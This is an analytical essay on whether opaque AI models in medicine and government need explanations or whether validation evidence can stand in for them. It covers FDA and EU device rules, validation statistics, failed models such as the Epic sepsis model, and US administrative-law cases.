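Two of the FDA's examples illustrate the boundary. Both products use the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, then give the doctor a ranked list of authorized treatments.

- The first ranks chemotherapy drugs. It provides the full reports of the studies with a summary of each one's strength, shows the basis of the ranking, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. It is not a device.
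- The second ranks treatments for depression. It tells the doctor which facts about the patient it used, but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. It is a device.

The chemotherapy product gives the doctor enough material to assemble her own justification for a treatment and compare it with the recommendation.

Another FDA example, closer to an opaque model, is software that reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The manufacturer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses summary performance figures. The FDA still classes it as a device because doctors do not learn exactly what information it considers, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. Evidence of accuracy alone does not qualify a product for the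 exemption, although it could help the same product pass device review.

### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, after drafts in 2017 and 2019. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes the agency's interpretation as much narrower than before. The FDA had planned not to enforce device requirements against some software for non-serious conditions, but the final guidance did not mention that plan. It also dropped a similar policy for software used by patients and caregivers, as Arnold & Porter (2022) noted. The FDA read the third condition strictly too, taking the view that software directs the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it if it gives a single specific output rather than a list of options.

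The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it later that month. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency did not seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. FDA Commissioner Martin Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The FDA still holds that software giving a single specific output fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A company can now sell this software without FDA review. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA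 would still regulate it, because the doctor would not have time to consider the basis of the prediction. The guidance gives examples of when only one option is appropriate but no general test, so companies have to judge that themselves.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not "a fundamental deregulatory shift". This is true of the fourth condition, which the FDA left largely unchanged. A company that sells a single-score product under the new policy must still enable doctors to review the basis of the score.

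### Could an unfaithful rationale qualify?

Suppose a company builds a chemotherapy adviser around a large language model. The model ranks drug A first because it learned from the records of hospitals that habitually prescribed that drug, but its written rationale cites three real trials in which drug A did well. A doctor who looks up the trials will find that the rationale describes them accurately. Nothing in it will reveal the hospitals' habit or prompt her to look for a fourth trial in which drug B did better.

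This product should fail under a strict reading of the guidance. The FDA faulted the mammogram product for not disclosing the variables that influenced its recommendations, and the three trials did not influence this product's recommendations. The agency also says recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information".

In practice the product might well pass. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, took a question about large language models at a public briefing, the transcript of which is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). He answered that software using one may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations, but that the FDA had no specific recommendations on what usability testing would demonstrate this. Testing might show that doctors understood the rationale and felt free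 to disagree with it, but not whether the rationale was faithful to how the software reached its recommendation.

The FDA might never see the rationale either, because a company that concludes its software is not a device does not need to submit it for review. The agency's advice to check whether an explanation misleads appears in its draft guidance on devices, so it does not cover a product whose explanation takes it out of that category.

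Faithfulness arguably matters little when the doctor has all the relevant evidence and time to weigh it. The fourth condition exists so that doctors rely on their own judgment, and if the three trials are sound and fit the patient, they justify choosing drug A whatever produced the ranking. But faithfulness does matter when the rationale is selective, as in this example, because the doctor then reviews only the evidence that favors the recommendation.

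### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, does not require manufacturers to explain individual outputs either. Instead of seeking authorization from a central agency, the manufacturer declares that its device meets the regulation's requirements. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body must first check the evidence. Notified bodies are independent organizations, often private companies, that national authorities designate and supervise.

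Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes, so a notified body must assess it. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm.

Manufacturers have to carry out a clinical evaluation, which means collecting and assessing clinical data to verify that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. They must keep it up to date after the device goes on sale. For software, official EU guidance from 2020 divides the evaluation into three parts:

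- **Valid clinical association:** the output corresponds to the condition or bodily state that the software targets.
- **Technical performance:** the software reliably and accurately produces the intended output from its inputs.
- **Clinical performance:** the output is clinically relevant when the intended users apply it to the intended patients.

A manufacturer can meet the first part without explaining how the device produces its scores if studies show that patients with higher scores more often have or develop the condition.

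The regulation's rules on technical documentation come closer to requiring an explanation. The file that a notified body examines must describe the device's principles of operation and its mode of action, "scientifically demonstrated if necessary". A strict reviewer could use those words to question the maker of an opaque model closely. But as with American premarket approval, the requirement concerns the device as a whole, and a description of the model's design and training, backed by test results, may satisfy it.

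Notified bodies concentrate on the development process. In 2024 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, adopted a common questionnaire for AI devices that covers data management, model development, testing and monitoring after sale. If a notified body has doubts about a device, it can also restrict the device's intended purpose to certain groups of patients, or require further clinical studies after the device goes on sale. These powers let it limit an opaque model to the uses that the evidence supports. The EU's AI Act adds transparency duties for many of these devices.

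European law also makes it harder to use evidence from an older product. A manufacturer may rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but the regulation lists software algorithms among the characteristics that must be similar. A company whose device uses a neural network would probably struggle to rely on data from a product without AI, whereas under 510(k) such a product can serve as the device's predicate.

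### Are the American routes too weak?

Kim thinks that the 510(k) route is unsuitable for AI. Comparing designs made sense for physical devices, because people can tell much of what a catheter or a leg brace does from its shape. The architecture of a neural network reveals very little about its behavior. Researchers have used the same basic type of network to recognize images, transcribe speech and classify particle collisions, so two models with similar designs may behave quite differently. Kim also compares chains of predicates to a game of telephone, because each new device resembles the one before it but may have little in common with the first.

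He also objects that the FDA classifies devices mainly by purpose, with little attention to their technology. Software that analyzes snoring and software that assesses strokes in the first hours are both in Class II. The EU rule would probably put them in different classes. The five largest American categories of AI devices, which contain nearly half of all such devices, have no special controls relevant to AI.

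A defensible criticism of the 510(k) route is that a manufacturer can often obtain clearance by showing that its software is accurate, without showing that patients do better. Kim overstates the problem when he writes that the route has no requirements for testing, "clinical or otherwise". McNamara and colleagues report that triage software needs a performance study, and in its 2025 draft the FDA asks manufacturers to test AI devices on data from sites that they did not use in development.

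Even so, this severe critic of the FDA wants regulators to require stronger empirical evidence from manufacturers, not explanations of their models. He argues that inspection cannot establish whether an opaque model is safe. He suggests, among other things, regulating medical AI as the FDA regulates drugs, or creating a new center within the agency to evaluate it. He rejects a proposal by the legal scholar Sara Gerke to scrutinize interpretable models less strictly, because people disagree about what counts as interpretable and some would accept a scoring system that gives only an illusion of understanding.

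Kim would instead draw the line between linear models, which add up separate contributions from each input, and nonlinear ones, in which the contributions interact. This line is clearer, but it does not match what people can understand. A short decision tree is nonlinear but easy to follow, while a linear formula with thousands of inputs may be too complex for anyone to follow.

The FDA has defended lighter review before sale by arguing that it gives patients earlier access to useful devices. In a 2015 guidance that Kim quotes, it said that controls after sale can sometimes reduce the data it needs beforehand. Delay does harm patients if an accurate device would have caught diseases that their doctors missed. But the FDA's argument depends on regulators noticing problems and acting on them quickly, and Kim thinks the agency has a poor record on both.

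Others think that the FDA already regulates too much. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* reports that the legal scholar Barbara Evans petitioned the agency over its guidance on decision-support software. She argued that the guidance raises constitutional concerns because it restricts the information physicians can obtain, and therefore what they can tell their patients. Her objection is strongest for products like the depression adviser, which draws on published studies that doctors could look up themselves. It is weaker for the mammogram product, which gives doctors a list of options but not the information they need to judge whether those options suit the patient.

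## How much evidence of accuracy can stand in for an explanation?

Device regulators in America and Europe accept proof that a product works and don't require an explanation of how it reaches each output. How safe this is depends on how good the proof is. Validation offers limited protection against very rare errors and errors that appear when new cases differ from those tested. Several models with good test scores have turned out to depend on something unrelated to the task.

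### What a sound validation needs

Every validation tests a model's outputs against a reference standard, which for a fraud model may be the findings of full investigations. If the model reproduces the standard's mistakes, they are counted as correct. Sepsis models are hard to validate because no single test confirms sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some researchers identify it from billing codes and others from laboratory results and signs of organ failure, so a model that predicts one definition well may do worse on another. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examines this problem in one of the most widely used hospital models.

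Developers also have to test on cases the model has not seen, since a large network can come close to memorizing its training examples. Test data can leak into training in ways that are easy to miss. A patient may have one scan in the training set and another in the test set, or a team may keep adjusting a model until its test score improves, which gradually turns the test set into training data.

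Testing a model on unseen cases from the developer's own site is not enough, because those cases come from the same scanners, the same kinds of patients and the same record-keeping habits as the training data. Results by subgroup also matter, because overall accuracy can hide poor performance in a small group. If a model is right about 98% of 950 patients from one group and 60% of 50 patients from another, its overall accuracy is still 96%.

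Someone has to keep measuring a model's accuracy after deployment, because the cases it is used on can come to differ from the cases it was tested on. This change, called distribution shift, happens when hospitals buy new equipment or people who commit fraud change their methods. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review which found that AI programs with strong evidence before sale "frequently" perform worse across varied clinical settings.

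### A 95% accurate detector that is usually wrong when it flags someone

Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud detector that flags 95% of fraudulent claimants (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of honest ones unflagged (its specificity). The agency runs it on 10,000 claimants, of whom 1% are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
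| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged claimants are fraudulent, so the detector's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, is about 16%. Most of the people it flags are honest because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, and 5% of the honest claimants is more people than 95% of the fraudulent ones. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% of all claimants correctly, compared with the detector's 95%.

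If 20% of the claimants were fraudulent, the same detector would flag 1,900 of them along with 400 honest people, and its positive predictive value would be 83%. A vendor that tests its product on a sample with a high proportion of known frauds can therefore report a much higher positive predictive value than an agency will see in practice. To reach 95% when only 1% of claimants are fraudulent, the detector could flag only about five honest people instead of 495, which would require a specificity of about 99.95%.

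The flag is a sensible reason for the agency to investigate a claimant, but a very poor reason to stop their payments. An explanation of each flag might help officials find the 95 real cases, but checking the claimants' bank records would probably help more. American courts consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. They also need to know how common the thing being detected is.

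### What a perfect test record leaves open

Suppose a model makes no errors in *n* independent tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which this chance equals 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 tests without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. An agency that relies on 3,000 error-free tests to decide 500,000 claims a year therefore cannot rule out 500 wrong decisions a year. That may be acceptable if a mistake means a late payment that the agency can correct. If a mistake can kill someone, and the institution wants to show that the error rate is below one in a million, it needs about three million error-free tests. A single error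 in those tests would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in a million.

Test results are weaker evidence of accuracy on rare cases. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare form of a disease, 3,000 tests will include about three such patients. Even if the model gets all three right, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for such patients is 63%. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the model will meet later. Ten scans from each of 300 patients provide less evidence than one scan from each of 3,000, and scans from one hospital, however many, can't establish how accurate the model will be at another.

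Random testing can therefore show that errors are uncommon, but it is bad at showing that a rare disaster will not happen. Testers can do better by collecting dangerous cases, and engineers can add limits that hold whatever the model does, such as a maximum dose on a drug pump. Understanding the model also helps people anticipate errors before enough of them occur to show up in the statistics. Once researchers knew that ECG electrodes could raise Sybil's lung cancer score, they could predict that it might overstate the risk for patients wearing them.

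### Three models whose scores misled

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign dates from the 1990s, when researchers were comparing ways to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that the neural network had the best AUC, at 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors. The researchers noticed the asthma pattern in another system rather than in the network itself. That system learned readable rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern.

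More testing on similar records would not have exposed the danger. Asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so counting asthma as protective improved the network's score on both. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of interpretable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It also counted chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Its AUC was 0.86, slightly higher than that of an opaque alternative, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy in this case.

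Zech and colleagues studied a different failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two places but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

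The explanation was that pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of those from NIH. Networks could also identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, based on the hospital alone, would have given an AUC of 0.86. To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which the two hospitals had either equal rates of pneumonia or rates that differed tenfold. Training with the tenfold difference improved the network's score on images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

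Researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that a model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in its data but not elsewhere. Testing at an outside site was enough to reveal that something was wrong with the X-ray model. Identifying the problem, and showing that more images from the same two hospitals would not fix it, required investigating what the network had learned.

The third case is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and set off alerts for 18% of all patients.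 Only 12% of the alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside evaluations of this first version of the model have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Timing explains part of that spread. The model recalculates its score throughout a patient's stay, and many evaluators count only the highest score. But a high score is of little use if it comes after a doctor has recognized the problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47 when they also left out scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, for instance by ordering a blood culture. The model's scores had apparently reflected doctors'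 suspicions, which were already in the record. A hospital could have guessed this from a list of the model's inputs and when staff enter them.

This case is weaker evidence against opaque models than people often think. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version of the model was a regression with fixed weights, which is far simpler than a neural network. Secrecy did more than complexity to hide the problem, and disclosure or earlier outside testing could have exposed it.

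All three models are now old, and Epic has replaced its own. The second version, released in November 2022, combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data, so it is harder to follow than the first. It also seems to work better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance varied widely between institutions, and staff still had to deal with many false alarms. As in the fraud example, a high AUC can accompany a low positive predictive value because most hospital patients do not have sepsis.

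### Missing validation and device recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) looks for evidence that skipping validation has consequences. In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

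Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren and Caiani (2026) similarly found that, among 903 devices, those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

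Neither result proves that validation prevents recalls. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways, and a study missing from a public summary may still exist. Lee and colleagues also counted some recalls for physical hazards, which may be unrelated to a model's predictions. Being publicly traded was more strongly associated with recalls than missing validation was, with an odds ratio of 5.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch early, though companies with more customers may just hear about more faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

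The recall studies do not compare opaque devices with interpretable ones either, so they cannot show whether explanations would have helped. They do weaken a common defense of opaque devices, because London's comparison with drugs depends on someone having run the trials. A hospital that buys an opaque device without clinical validation lacks both an explanation and the evidence meant to replace it.

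### What simulated patients can establish

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. The company announced it as *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, while physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

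*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. A language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom ranks the possible diagnoses while another argues against the leading one. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases only what the panel requests. A third, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one, using a scoring guide that physicians wrote.

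This validation is careful. The published diagnoses provide a reference standard. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases out of development, and most of those appeared after the underlying models' training data ended, so the system could not have solved them from memory. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away. They also graded a sample of the diagnoses and mostly agreed with the Judge. The results are strong evidence that MAI-DxO can choose informative questions and solve very hard cases, and this evidence does not depend on explaining its individual answers.

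A hospital also needs to know the false positive rate, which Nori and colleagues could not measure because none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A doctor who suspected a rare disease in everyone would do well on such cases but badly in a clinic. The emergency cases partly answer this objection. Another limitation is that when the panel ordered a test that was not in the file, the Gatekeeper generated a plausible result that fitted the case. Real results are sometimes late or wrong, and real patients forget things. The physicians also worked alone, without the specialists they would normally consult.

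No one received treatment based on the diagnoses either, so the study did not test whether patients would do better. An earlier study in *Science*, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), comes closer to practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model real emergency department cases, among other tests, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. Real records remove the need for invented test results, but at least some of these patients had already been treated, so the model could not help or harm them.

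Microsoft next plans to test its diagnostic system at Beth Israel Deaconess. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that researchers will test how well the system sorts emergency waiting room patients by urgency. Patients will talk to it directly, and physicians will assess them independently. Comparing the two assessments should show the system's false positive rate among ordinary patients. To learn whether the system improves patients' health, researchers would still need a trial in which doctors act on its advice for some patients and not for others.

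### Outputs that people can check one at a time

All this evidence concerns how often a system is right. But an institution can verify some outputs individually, and for those it hardly needs a track record or an explanation.

A mathematical proof written for a proof checker is the clearest example of an output that people can verify without an explanation. A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows, even if an opaque model wrote the proof and its previous hundred attempts were wrong. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they can do that without knowing how the model found the proof. People can also check some more ordinary outputs directly. If a model flags two invoices as duplicates, an auditor can compare them.

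Diagnoses are harder to check. A biopsy can confirm that a suspicious spot is cancer, and then it no longer matters why the model flagged it. But biopsies are invasive, and doctors seldom perform them on patients the model rates as low risk. A hospital may therefore confirm nearly all the model's correct alarms while learning little about the cancers the model missed.

Other outputs have no good reference standard. Suppose experienced officials often disagree about whether a claimant is fit for work, and no later event settles who was right. A developer can measure how often a model agrees with past officials, but 95% agreement could come partly from copying their prejudices. Deciding such a case correctly largely means applying the right criteria to the facts, so an agency cannot show that its decision is correct without giving reasons. Agreement with past officials is much weaker evidence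 of accuracy than agreement with confirmed cancer diagnoses.

Sometimes there is a standard for checking a model's predictions, but the results come too late. Nobody can fully check a prediction of six-year cancer risk until six years have passed, and by then the developer may have replaced the model and the hospital may have replaced its scanners. Developers can report one-year results in the meantime, but a model that finds existing tumors well may be much worse at predicting future ones.

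### When acting on a prediction hides whether it was right

Using an AI system can also prevent an institution from collecting evidence of the system's accuracy. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid the loan. If the benefits agency investigates only the people its detector flags, it will discover the 495 honest people among them but not the five frauds the detector missed. Even if the detector caught only half of all frauds, the agency's files would contain 50 successful cases and no record of the other 50 frauds.

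When staff respond well to a model's correct predictions, the model can appear less accurate than it is. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent the condition, and the alert will then appear in the hospital's records as a false alarm.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors use a model to predict which patients will not recover after cardiac arrest, and withdraw life support from those with the worst scores, nearly all of those patients will die, including any who would otherwise have recovered, and the model will look very accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a deployed model can still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well while its use harms some of them, so monitoring its accuracy would not reveal the harm.

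An institution can recover some of the missing evidence by setting the model's advice aside in a random sample of cases. A lender could approve a few applicants it would otherwise refuse. The agency could investigate 1,000 claimants whom the detector did not flag. It would expect to find about five frauds if the detector caught only half of all frauds, but fewer than one if it caught 95%. Where the stakes allow it, an institution can run a randomized trial to compare decisions made with and without the model.

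No hospital could withdraw life support at random to see who would have lived. It could continue treatment for some patients with poor scores, but this would burden families and take beds from other patients who need them. Until someone collects that evidence, doctors have to ask what the prediction is based on. They can learn something about the patient from a score that reflects severe brain damage, but not from one that reflects how early other hospitals gave up on similar patients, even though both scores could have the same record of accuracy.

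## May a US government agency act on an output it cannot explain?

No general rule of American law stops a federal agency from using a model whose outputs it cannot explain. Courts review the reasons an agency gives for a decision and the evidence behind them, and an agency can often supply both without knowing what drove the model's output. The decision is harder to defend in court when the output is the agency's only reason for it, or when someone who loses a job or a benefit cannot check the result.

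### What a court looks for

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on those words is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement in 1981 because nearly all carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified the change because, even if the belts would do little good, it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

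Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data, consider every important aspect of the problem, and ignore factors that Congress did not want it to consider. Its explanation must fit the evidence and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A reviewing court does not ask whether it would have made the same choice.

The agency also has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. The commission relied on earlier court decisions that did not support the refusal, and the Supreme Court would not uphold the order on grounds the commission had not adopted. The commission then reached the same result with a new explanation, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. An agency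 that used a model therefore can't defend its decision by having a data scientist work out what the score must have reflected after the lawsuit has begun. But it can make the decision again and give proper reasons.

The Act requires less explanation for everyday refusals. Under section 555(e), an agency that denies a written request must include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is confirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. Other statutes are stricter. For example, when the Social Security Administration refuses disability benefits, it must discuss the evidence in its decision and give reasons in understandable language.

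### Why judges rarely ask what officials were thinking

In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards. The dealers fought him in court for years, and their lawyers questioned him under oath about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that the lawyers should never have questioned him this way. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how she reached a decision, and the Court thought that officials deserved similar respect.

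In most cases, a court tests the justification the agency wrote down and does not investigate what actually caused the decision. But under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a court can question officials after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", or if they left no record of their reasons. In the 2019 census case, the Supreme Court concluded that the government's stated reason was contrived.

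If a disability examiner refuses a claim because an opaque model gave it a low score, but cites only a doctor's report that she found afterwards, a court will ask whether the report supports the refusal and will probably never hear about the score. The claimant would need evidence of bad faith to prove that the report was a pretext, and she may not even know that the agency has a model.

It is less clear that *Morgan* protects the score itself. A score or a log entry is not anybody's mental process, so the claimant could argue that it belongs in the record the court reviews. The agency would probably compare it to an adviser's internal memo, which normally stays out of the record. An earlier ruling in the same dispute, from 1936, gives the claimant some help because it established that "the one who decides must hear". This means the responsible official must consider the evidence, although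 subordinates may sift and summarize it for her. An official who signs whatever the model recommends without considering the evidence does not meet that requirement.

### What courts have required of scientific models

Agencies were using computer models that few judges could follow long before machine learning became common, and courts have mostly deferred to the agencies. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own field at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes, but not on factual predictions.

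Courts do not always require a known mechanism either. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), industry groups argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not limit fine particles in the air without identifying how they damage the body. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, holding that studies linking the particles to illness and death were enough. (The Supreme Court later reversed other parts of the ruling.) London's point about lithium has some support in administrative law. But anyone could understand the pattern the EPA relied on, which was that more people fell ill or died where the air contained more particles. With an opaque model, people may know neither the mechanism nor the pattern.

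Deference also has conditions. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the same appeals court accepted that a model may be imperfect, but required an agency to explain the model's assumptions and methodology and to defend them fully if someone challenges them. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the EPA had used a laboratory test to predict how much poison would seep out of treated waste from aluminum smelters after burial. The EPA kept using the test even though it knew that measurements at the disposal site showed far more arsenic and fluoride than the test predicted. The court held that an agency may not rely on a model that bears "no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent".

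Nobody had to understand the chemistry to see that the EPA's predictions were wrong. Validation results can therefore defeat an agency's case in court as well as support it. A challenger doesn't need to know how a model works if they can show that it fails on the cases where the agency uses it.

Sometimes, though, a court wants an agency to explain how its model reached a result. In 2005 the federal trucking safety agency kept a rule that let drivers spend 11 hours a day at the wheel, up from an older limit of 10, relying on a model of how crash risk changes with hours of driving. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), the D.C. appeals court struck down the longer limit because the agency had not shown the public its method in time for comment and had not explained critical parts of the calculation. An agency with an opaque model might meet the first objection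 by publishing its data, code and training method. The second would be harder to meet if the agency could not explain how the model got from hours of driving to a level of risk.

### Is describing the model enough?

*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) argues that agencies can lawfully use machine learning despite its opacity. It distinguishes "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what officials are doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires officials to say why. American law has never demanded anything close to total transparency of either kind. The paper concludes that an agency can meet its legal duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's "purpose, design, and basic functioning".

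This position fits the older model cases fairly well. An agency could state what it asked the model to predict and why that matters under the statute. It could describe the training data and report the error rate on data not used in training. Outsiders could challenge any of this, for example by showing that the data came from the wrong population, and a judge could follow the dispute without understanding the model's parameters.

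Coglianese and Lehr also separate algorithms whose outputs determine what the government does from those that merely inform an official. Most government uses at the time only informed officials. Local governments used machine learning to choose which restaurants to inspect, and federal agencies used it to select tax returns for audit and fishing boats for inspection. The argument is strongest for these uses. As Bell observes, the law generally does not count the burden of an investigation as a harm, and someone who has followed the rules should not be penalized at the end of it. If an inspector finds rats in a restaurant kitchen, the penalty rests on that evidence and hardly depends on why she visited.

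Bell is much more doubtful when a model decides the outcome, and he relies on a labor case, *Allentown Mack v. NLRB* (1998). A company refused to bargain with a union, saying it had a reasonable doubt that most of its workers still supported the union. The National Labor Relations Board claimed to accept such doubts, but in practice it made employers prove that the union had lost its majority. The Supreme Court held that an agency cannot announce one standard and apply another, however consistently it does so. Bell thinks a trained model does the same thing, because it "creates a standard different from that announced" and applies it out of sight. Even the head of the agency cannot say precisely what policy the model applies.

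The comparison works better for some statutes than for others. If Congress has asked an agency to decide whether licensing a pilot would endanger the public, a model that predicts accidents well may be better evidence on that question. If the statute lists the conditions for a benefit, a model trained to imitate past decisions may be relying on something that is only correlated with those conditions. An agency that cannot see the model's rule will have trouble telling whether that has happened. Good test results may not settle it, since a model that relies on such a correlate can be very accurate on ordinary cases.

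Other critics think that describing the model leaves out too much. Strandburg warns against leaving the logic of rules unexamined, and her warning applies directly to an agency that offers only data and test results. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's story about the official who talks about her appointment instead of the refusal also applies directly to such an agency.

### A licensing rule for truck drivers

Bell tests his doubts on a hypothetical regulation. An AI system finds that accidents among long-haul truck drivers correlate with their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. The licensing agency puts these three factors into a grid and uses it to grant or refuse licenses. Anyone can read the rule, but nobody knows why it works.

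Bell expects courts to strike down the licensing rule as arbitrary unless the agency can show an intuitive or causal connection between the factors and dangerous driving. He disagrees with Coglianese and Lehr on this, citing an earlier article of theirs. Some other factor may explain the correlation. Drivers who want a license would work on their credit scores instead of their driving, and nobody can change a genetic marker. The public could not comment usefully on the proposal, because critics would have to prove that the correlation was a coincidence or discover its cause themselves.

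Agencies have made similarly crude rules before. In 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration barred airlines from using pilots aged 60 or over, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Bell points out that many older pilots had a lower risk than many younger ones. A federal appeals court left the rule in place. The rule was unfair to some healthy pilots, but everyone could see why age was relevant, and a pilots' union could challenge the rule by arguing about heart disease.

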